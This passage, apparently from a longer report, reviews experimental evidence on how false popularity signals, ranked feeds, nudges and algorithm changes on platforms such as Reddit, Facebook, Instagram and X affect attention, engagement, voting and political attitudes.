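The counts in those experiments were true, though some songs got lucky early on. Salganik and Watts (2008) let true counts build up in two worlds, then falsified them by reversing the ranking within each. The most popular song traded counts and list positions with the least popular, the second traded with the 47th, and so on. Because the list was sorted by popularity, the false counts could influence listeners both through copying and through the promotion of songs near the top.

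Van de Rijt (2019) later reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap favoured the worse song. The false counts brought these songs extra downloads, and a few of the songs stayed ahead of their better rivals in total downloads after the swap. But the false advantage shrank in every pair, and in most pairs the better song got more downloads from then on. Among the later visitors, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, though the second is effectively a tie. The experiment also ended before the process had finished.

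Van de Rijt's explanation is that a false lead lasts only if the next people choose the item at least as often as the displayed rate. Suppose 15% of people would choose a song on their own, but the display shows 95%. If people split the difference between their own taste and the display, 55% choose it. Once the number of new people matches the number in the initial display, the display shows 75%, and 45% of the next group choose the song. The false count has strongly influenced everyone so far, but the song's lead is still shrinking. If this continues, the display eventually falls to 15%.

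The original Music Lab data show a similar recovery. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched their quality, with 1 a perfect match. The figures below are averages over the eight worlds. The last column gives the match for a sample of the same size from people who saw no counts.

| Version | Earlier half | Later half | No counts (later half) |
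|---|---|---|---|
| Counts shown, random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Counts shown, sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correction was close to complete in the first version, but about half of the original gap remained in the sorted version, although Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete in both. In one sorted world, the match got worse, and a song that did not stand out in the other worlds stayed ahead of the one that ranked first in all of them.

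Van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online to see how a false lead in popularity corrects over time. They made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, pieces of music or election candidates. Among people who saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Most of the others saw invented counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices, and the counts then updated as people chose. The first hundred people picked the less popular option about half the time. Later groups picked it less often, and the other option ended up with a majority in all seven cases. Because everyone saw both options, the experiment tests only copying.

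The software linked each of about 550 other people to two earlier participants, some of them fictitious, and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the software recorded that choice automatically. This time, the worse option kept its lead in the election and in a choice between environmental ideas, but not in the other five cases.

Some arithmetic shows why limited exposure helps a false lead so much. Let p be the worse option's current share and a the chance that someone who sees both options picks it. On average, the share among newcomers differs from the current share by

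p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

This is positive whenever a is above one half. At a share of 93%, about 86% of newcomers see only the worse option and 13% get a choice. The worse option keeps its lead if just over half of that 13% choose it. With counts alone, it would need 93% of everyone. In the two cases where the lead held, 54% and 55% of those with a choice picked the worse option.

Van de Rijt's exposure rule is stricter than that of most feeds, where people can scroll down to less popular posts. Still, the comparison suggests that false popularity lasts longer when it also determines what people see. A temporary lead can be useful too, as van de Rijt acknowledges, and a false impression meant to influence an election only needs to last until polling day.

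### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment on a working news site similar to Reddit, where users voted each other's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each new comment one up vote, one down vote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, including those given no vote, which received more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings, according to UPI (2013).

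A fake up vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. MIT News reports that these comments ended with average ratings 25% higher than untreated ones and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. But the average comment received only about three ratings, so a 25% increase comes to less than one point.

Fake down votes had no lasting effect on average, because they led some people to vote the comment down and others to vote it up, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who worked on Music Lab, wondered whether this asymmetry between up and down votes was specific to a site whose users were generally friendly. Herding on up votes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the section called "fun".

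The result for the next viewer is evidence of copying because that viewer was already looking at the comment. But a fake vote might also have attracted a different kind of voter without changing anyone's judgement. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. The fake votes attracted more voters, but the team found little sign that these voters were more inclined to approve. The proportion of up votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change in opinion about the comment.

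Adding a lot of false popularity may not work much better than adding a little. In an earlier field experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, researchers gave new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter no donations, one or four. Projects given four went on to collect about eight times as many donations as those given none, but only about twice as many as those given one, and that second difference could have been due to chance. The gifts had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal. In another experiment, people were only slightly more willing to sign a petition that displayed over a million signatures than one that displayed fewer than 100 (67% compared with 62%).

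### Position against visible counts

Several experiments compare the effect of a visible count with the effect of a good position. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, asked people recruited online to recommend science stories from a list of 100. To measure the effect of position, they first showed the stories in random order without vote counts. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. They then showed other participants real vote counts and estimated the effect of the counts after accounting for position and content. The counts had about half as much effect as either position or content.

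Participants who saw counts opened fewer stories, but recommended 66% of the ones they opened, compared with 50% without counts. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts affected people's judgement of the stories as well as their attention to them. They also found an advantage in displaying counts, which reduced people's effort without lowering the quality of the recommendations.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the presence nor the size of upvote and comment counts significantly affected which posts people chose. The 585 participants, all Reddit users, saw screenshots of the site's "popular" feed and selected posts they would like to read. The same ten posts appeared in different positions for different people, with the counts either visible or hidden. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection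 by about 40%, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

All ten posts had already reached Reddit's most popular feed, so people may have learned little from their counts. A fake count on an obscure post could matter more. A post's position did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was, which suggests that promotion can direct attention to content without changing opinions of it.

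### A ranking that learns from its readers

The positions in those screenshots were fixed in advance, whereas on a real service today's clicks determine tomorrow's positions. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) reproduced this feedback loop with human participants in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Their news site ranked articles by popularity but never showed readers how popular each article was, so the experiment tests the effect of promotion without readers copying each other's choices.

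Their model gives every article and every reader a political stance from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). A reader chooses one of ten articles, and the chance of choosing a particular one is proportional to

β^(10 − position) × C

where β measures how much a higher position helps and C measures how much readers with that stance favour articles with the article's stance. The reader may then "highlight" the article, which means saying they would like or share it on social media.

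Left, centre and right-leaning readers each have their own ranking. A plain click adds 1 to an article's popularity in the reader's own group, and a highlighted click (one with a like) adds 1 + η. In the other groups' rankings, the same action adds only (1 − λ) times as much. η is the reward for engagement and λ is the degree of personalisation. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when it is 1, each group's ranking depends only on that group's clicks. With η at 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 plain clicks.

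The first experiment measured how people behave when the ranking doesn't respond to them. In May and June 2025, 432 US residents stated their views on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they chose from ten articles about a single event, labelled left, centre or right and listed in random order. The estimate for β was 1.09, which means an article in first place gets about 2.2 times the clicks it would get in tenth. Readers favoured articles that matched their stance. Those with the most extreme views were the most likely to highlight what they read, at 50% on the left and 47% on the right, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

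Together, these habits could push a ranking towards the extremes. Readers with strong views choose more extreme articles and like them more often. A ranking that rewards likes moves those articles up, and more moderate readers on the same side then click on them because they are near the top.

The second experiment tested this with 1,534 people and rankings that updated after each reader. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list (λ = 0, η = 0). The other fully personalised the list and strongly rewarded highlights (λ = 1, η = 100). The team ran each version three times per topic, with about 250 readers per run. They measured extremism as the average distance of the chosen articles from the political centre, and polarization as the gap between the average stances of the articles chosen by right-leaning and left-leaning readers.

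Extremism was higher with the second version on all four topics, though the difference for climate change was not statistically significant. Polarization was higher on every topic except gender policies. Left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones, while centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 in the shared list to 5.5 in the list for right-leaning readers, while extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

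Because each reader's clicks affect what the next reader sees, clicks within a run are not independent. D'Ignazi and colleagues repeated their tests on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks and found the same pattern of significant results, but three runs per topic were too few for a test that counts each run as one observation. The experiment also changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so it can't separate their effects. In the team's simulations, each increased both extremism and polarisation, and personalisation had the stronger effect.

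Polarization in this experiment refers only to what people clicked. The team did not measure whether participants changed their opinions or came to dislike the other side more. The participants were also paid to use an artificial site, and their likes and shares were hypothetical. Nobody faked any engagement, but the ranking rule would have given a fake like the same weight as a sincere one. Readers with strong views had extra influence only because they supplied more of the engagement that the rule rewarded.

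### Recent tests of false signals

On Facebook, visible activity seems to attract more activity. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which researchers paid to show people posts with either two existing comments or none. The comments increased later engagement by 0.065 percentage points, or 13% of a baseline of about 0.5%, which is roughly one extra reaction for every 1,500 people. The experiment tests how people respond to visible activity, but that response may not be only copying, since comments also give readers something to argue with. A reaction to a post also need not mean agreement with it.

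False popularity can influence AI agents too. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents chose which scientific papers to read after seeing how many earlier agents had supposedly selected each one. The researchers set up ten pairs of agent communities and randomly inflated the starting counts of ten papers in one community and of ten different papers in its partner. The papers appeared in the same order in both communities, so only the counts could favour the inflated papers. In all ten pairs, agents chose papers more often in the community where those papers had inflated counts. If the counts had no effect, that would happen about once in a thousand tries.

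False approval may have less effect on the people who receive it. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots. Some awards praised the recipient's logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, while others said the recipient had won a lottery. The awards did not make recipients more active or increase their impact on the site, and lottery awards from bots may have reduced both. However, the awards did encourage users to communicate directly with one another. The null result on activity provides little evidence about whether an audience copies what looks popular or whether a ranker promotes it.

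None of these experiments fed false engagement into a major platform's recommender to see what it would promote. The closest evidence is observational. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (Castaldo, Frasca et al., 2022) studied how YouTube removes views it considers fake. It found that a video's final view count was not independent of the fake views it had received, and that most corrections came relatively late in the video's life. By then, the inflated counts could have influenced both viewers and the recommender, but the study could not establish whether they had, because YouTube publishes no information about fake views.

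## Trials of nudges and prompts on large populations

A list sorted by popularity influences people by arranging their options, so it counts as a nudge as defined earlier. Governments, universities and companies have tested other nudges on far more people than the music and news experiments reached. Most were letters, emails and reminders that urged people to save, pay a fine or get vaccinated. According to *Scaling Nudges* (2025), hundreds of organisations adopted such methods after early successes, but the methods had smaller effects at scale than people had expected.

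### Averages before and after correction

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies with 2.1 million participants. They reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. If half of a group would do something anyway, a nudge of that size would raise the share to about two thirds. They also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

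That average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. Suppose a nudge does nothing, and many teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom get the nudge. About one team in forty will find, by chance, a positive effect of 0.4 SD or more, large enough to count as statistically significant. If only those teams publish, the published average will be about 0.47 SD. If each team tested 10,000 people instead, and again only those with significant positive results published, the average would be only about 0.05 SD, because chance differences between groups are smaller in larger trials.

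Publication bias leads to a shortage of results that fall short of significance and to larger effects in smaller studies. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used both patterns to correct the average effect. They fitted many statistical models to the same data and averaged the estimates, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. Some models estimate how much less likely unsuccessful results are to be published, and adjust for the missing ones. Others estimate how effects shrink as studies become more precise, and extrapolate to a perfectly precise study.

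The corrected average was 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. A nudge with that average effect would raise a share of 50% to just under 52%. The data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect, so they didn't show that nudges fail, although the paper's title is easy to misread that way. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 SD, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

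The results also differed by type of nudge. The evidence favoured an average effect of zero by 34 to 1 for nudges that provide information, and by 9 to 1 for reminders and other help with following through on intentions. For changes to how options are arranged, the estimate was 0.12 SD and the evidence was inconclusive. This estimate is the most relevant to ranked feeds, which work by arranging options, but it is also the least certain of the three.

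Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero average. About 91% of the effects in the data are positive, so a true average near zero implies that many trials in which nudges backfired went unpublished. The correction produces this result because its models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If most nudges have almost no effect and a few have large ones, the published results could look the same without so many unpublished trials, and the true average would be above zero. The data alone can't show which explanation is right.

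Both sides agree that the effects of nudges vary widely. Using the model from Maier and colleagues, Replication Index calculates that the nudges with positive effects average 0.26 SD. That average doesn't help someone who has to choose a nudge in advance, since any wide bell curve centred near zero has a positive half. It matters more to a company that can test twenty versions on its users and keep the best.

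Larger syntheses have not resolved the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes one in which Hu and co-authors pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27 SD. It was 0.29 after one correction for publication bias but 0.004 after another, which adjusts for larger effects in small studies. Hu and co-authors warn that the second method can overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included financial incentives and skills training as well as nudges. Its average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 SD after correction.

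Messages about what other people do are the nudges most similar to a visible like count. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of such messages about health. The average effect was small and disappeared after correction, although effects varied a lot between studies.

### Trials with complete records

Statistical corrections can only estimate the results of missing trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem by obtaining every trial that two US "nudge units", teams that help government agencies apply behavioural research, had run since 2015. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of the units' randomised trials with 26 from academic journals, using only trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone enrolled in a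 savings plan.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People in the trials | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

In the nudge units' trials, nudges raised the share of people who acted from about 17.3% to 18.7%, an increase of 1.4 percentage points. Practitioners had predicted this fairly well, with a median forecast of 1.95 points. The median academic researcher expected 4 points.

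DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial if it had no significant result. They calculate that the academic average would have been about 3.9 points without this filter, so selective publication explains 60 to 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. The academics more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choice, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue that averages like the academic one are often meaningless, because they include invalid tests and combine results that can't sensibly be compared.

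The 1.4-point figure is good evidence about official letters and emails, but it may understate what a platform could do because both samples leave out changes to defaults. Feeds have many defaults, including infinite scroll, which loads more posts unless the user stops. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries that found organ-donor registration was nearly 60 points higher where the law registers people automatically. The countries may differ in other ways, and people who never opt out haven't necessarily formed a view on donation.

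DellaVigna and Linos point out that a small effect can also be worth having if it costs almost nothing. An increase of 1.4 percentage points among ten million people means that 140,000 more people take the intended action.

### A message to 61 million people

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment that Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. About 98% of adult users in the experiment saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It included a button for announcing that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 1% saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and another 1% saw no message.

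The team matched about 6 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with friends than among those who saw no message. The message without friends had no detectable effect on turnout, which suggests that showing friends mattered more than the reminder.

To turn this into a number of votes, the team used the following calculation:

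extra votes = effect × matched users who saw the message ÷ share of voter records checked

The researchers had records from only 13 states, with about 40% of registered voters, so the total must be divided by 0.4. For 2010, this gives 0.004 × 6 million ÷ 0.4, or 60,000 votes. This estimate excludes any effect on people whose records the team couldn't match, so the true number could be higher. The team attributed another 280,000 votes to people whose close friends had seen the message.

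Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, compared about 14.5 million people assigned to see the banner and news of their friends' voting with 150,139 assigned to see neither. Turnout was 74.08% in the first group and 73.91% in the second, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimated effect to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). This intention-to-treat estimate includes people who never logged in that day. Among those who did, the estimate was 0.35 points.

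Most of the uncertainty comes from the small comparison group. It had 150,139 people, so chance alone could shift its measured turnout by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, and adding millions more people to the other group would not reduce that. The team estimated about 90,000 extra votes in 2012, but applying the same formula to the two ends of the confidence interval gives a range of about 11,000 to 160,000.

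The team also estimated that each close friend who saw the banner raised a person's chance of voting by 0.10 percentage points. With an average of five close friends per person, this comes to another 180,000 votes. This figure depends on more assumptions than the direct effect, including that comments and tags on Facebook show who is a close friend. News of friends' voting placed among ordinary posts in the feed had no detectable effect on the recipients' friends. It also lacked the banner's button and link to polling places, so its position may not be the only reason for the difference.

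### Hiding emotional posts

The voting experiments added a message to the feed. In January 2012, Facebook tested the effect of hiding posts, which is closer to what ranking does. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results. For one week, software hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer positive posts from their friends, others saw fewer negative ones, and comparison groups had posts hidden at random. The software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words.

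The researchers then counted emotional words in what these people wrote. Seeing fewer positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in every thousand, and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations.

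Kramer and his co-authors argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. As in the voting studies, the total comes from multiplying a small effect by a large population, but here it is harder to interpret. An extra vote counts in full, even if a message produces only one for every few hundred people who see it. One fewer positive word per thousand across a whole population could mean that a few people felt much worse or that nobody felt any different. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, because people may match the tone of what they read, or write about the same events, without feeling happier or sadder.

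The study caused an outcry, mainly about consent. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints were that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. PNAS then published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which the editors acknowledged questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* pointed out that users in the 2010 voting experiment had not known they were taking part either.

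### Nudges that adjust to each person

Each of these experiments used a few fixed treatments. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continually adjusts to each person as it collects data about them. A navigation app, for example, changes its advice when a driver ignores it and uses data from other drivers, whereas a speed bump is the same for everyone. Yeung argued that hypernudges are especially powerful because they are networked, constantly updated and pervasive. A feed that reorders itself after every click fits this description.

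Personalisation adds more when people differ more in which messages they respond to. Suppose half of a population responds only to message A and the other half only to message B, and the right message raises a person's chance of acting by 4 percentage points. Sending everyone the same message has an average effect of 2 points, and matching everyone perfectly has an effect of 4. If everyone responds equally to both messages, matching adds nothing. We can't tell which case is more realistic from the wide variation between nudge studies, because those studies used different nudges for different purposes.

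Duckworth, Ko, Milkman and colleagues (2025) tested a simple kind of personalisation in *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost student math achievement*, sending weekly emails to about 140,000 US teachers whose pupils used an online maths programme. Compared with plain reminders, 15 kinds of nudge raised pupils' progress by 1.9% on average over four weeks. Progress was 2.3% higher with emails that included statistics about the teacher's own class than with emails that didn't. Personalisation therefore seems to have mattered about as much as the rest of the nudge, but the total effect was only a few per cent. The comparison between personalised and other emails was exploratory, and the two groups of emails may have differed in other ways.

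Software can also choose whom to nudge. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2025) analysed reminders sent to US college students about renewing their financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised the share of students who applied early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. They estimated that reminding only half of the students, chosen by their preferred method, would achieve about 75% of that increase. The chosen half would therefore respond about three times as strongly as the rest. Because the rest would still respond, leaving them out would reduce the number of messages but would not increase applications.

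Personalisation helped in both trials, but the effects stayed small. Neither trial tested the continual adjustment that Yeung had in mind. Unlike a feed, the emails did not change from moment to moment in response to what each person had just done. The trials also did not test arguments tailored to a person's beliefs, which chatbots can now produce.

### Prompting an act people already favour

Athey and her co-authors found that reminders worked best on students who had a middling chance of applying early without one. Targeting the students least likely to apply early gave worse results. One explanation is that a reminder helps people who intend to act but might forget, and does little for people who don't intend to act.

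*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites further evidence that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether they were told about the nudge. If so, covertness, which some definitions of manipulation require, may make little difference to how well a nudge works.

Facebook's election message encouraged people to vote, but about 74% of the matched users voted in 2012 even without it. The voting records show who voted but not whom they voted for, so these experiments provide no evidence that the message changed anyone's political preferences.

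A platform could still change the result of an election without changing anyone's mind. Suppose it showed a reminder to vote only to people it predicted would support one candidate. If the reminder increased turnout by 0.24 percentage points, as in 2012, showing it to about 224,000 people would produce 537 extra votes, which was George W. Bush's official margin in Florida in 2000. This assumes the predictions are right and ignores any effect on recipients' friends, who might support the other side. Facebook chose recipients at random, so its experiments measured the effect of a reminder without steering votes towards a party.

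Prompts may also change habits if they continue for long enough. Mertens and colleagues describe a trial with more than 600,000 US households in which letters comparing each home's energy use with that of similar neighbours reduced consumption by an average of 2%. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the effect of such letters fades by only 10 to 20% a year after they stop, which suggests that some households form new habits. These habits can reduce consumption even if people don't care more about saving energy.

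A prompt can also affect how a platform ranks posts. Unless engineers discount clicks that come from notifications, the recommender may count them as signs of interest and show the person more similar posts.

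## Experiments that switch a platform's algorithm on or off

Facebook's emotional-posts experiment hid some posts for one week. Later experiments changed the ranking for much longer and then asked people about their politics. Most replaced a ranked feed with a chronological one, or removed some content from it, and found almost no change in attitudes. An experiment on X also moved people from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and some of their opinions changed.

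### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let 17 outside academics work with its own researchers to design experiments on its platforms for the 2020 US presidential election. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings. Participants accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds, answered surveys before and after the election, and shared data on their activity on the platform.

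In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Andrew Guess and his colleagues gave a random group of participants a chronological feed for three months. Participants who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that some participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

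A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. About 14.6 million users saw the invitation to take part, and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take surveys and share their activity.

The third reduced what people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran it with 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. On a typical day, a participant with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. A participant with the altered feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

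All three changes had clear effects on what people saw on Facebook:

| | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Political content, compared with usual | | up 15% | down nearly 20% | down slightly |
| Untrustworthy sources, compared with usual | | up 69% | down 31% | down 28% |

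The teams did not all define untrustworthy sources in the same way, so the last row gives only a rough comparison.

The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. It had no detectable effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or turnout. Its effects may have offset each other, since it reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43% but increased content from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares did not measurably change political attitudes either, but participants ended up knowing less about the news because the reshares had included reliable reporting as well as rumours.

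Nyhan and colleagues had the most precise results. Seven of their eight main attitude measures moved by 0.03 SD or less, and they could rule out an effect as large as 0.12 SD on any of the eight. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with poor digital skills, and none of their 272 estimates was statistically significant. The change did make people more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

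Two more experiments from the same project produced null results. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and his colleagues reduced exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), researchers removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the study.

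Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may already have been around too long, or people may get their political information from too many other sources. Nyhan and colleagues add that there was little political content to remove. For the median Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%.

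### Emergency measures in the comparison feed

The experiments compared altered feeds with Facebook's ranked feed at a time when the ranking differed somewhat from usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud and other harmful content. Guess and his colleagues had not reported these changes. Their study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Readers could take this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm ordinarily protects people from misinformation.

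Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained 59. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's count by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have contained about 78 such posts without them. The algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

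That correction is only illustrative. The two teams classified sources differently, and the measured drop began almost six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment, which would make the correction smaller. But a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of the measures' effect.

The public knows little about most of the 63 measures. Dean Jackson's *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) describes the twelve covered in a leaked memo he helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. Some cut a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so 60% confidence meant a 60% cut. Others demoted low-quality news publishers or posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in early December,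 so the comparison feed changed again before the experiments ended.

Guess and his co-authors stood by their methods and results, according to Jackson, and said they had already warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison itself, because participants were still assigned to feeds at random and the differences between groups reflect the feeds they had in those months. It is a weaker defence of any conclusion about Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. The emergency measures targeted hate speech and incitement, the kinds of post most likely to make people hostile, so people who kept the ranked feed may have seen a calmer version than usual. The null results on polarization therefore can't rule out a larger effect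 from the usual ranked feed.

The dispute is also about who controls the evidence. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, argues that the academics depended on Meta's classifiers and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to assess its independence, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". But he described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

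Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, raises the comparison problem again in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). In the experiment on untrustworthy sources, the emergency measures had already cleaned up both groups' feeds. The experiment removed only about three more of the 250 posts a typical Facebook participant saw each day. It also covered only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice, and state-backed influence operations often rotate accounts to stay below such thresholds.

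### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the platform's permission because, in 2023, X let every user choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Between July and September, 4,965 people completed both surveys. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

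Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created four groups. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed ranked | Switched algorithm off |
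|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first two columns show the effect of switching the algorithm on. People who switched it on gave 4.7 percentage points more priority (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

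With many survey questions, a few are likely to show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on shifted the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would raise the share of a group on the conservative side of some dividing line from half to just under 55%. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who did not keep to their assigned feed.

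The last two columns show no comparable effect of switching the algorithm off. The combined index moved by 0.02 SD in the conservative direction. A small sample doesn't explain this, because the groups that began on the ranked feed were three times as large. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out anything close to a full reversal.

People's views on several issues shifted, but neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization (dislike of the other side), and both estimates were close to zero. The shifts in views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

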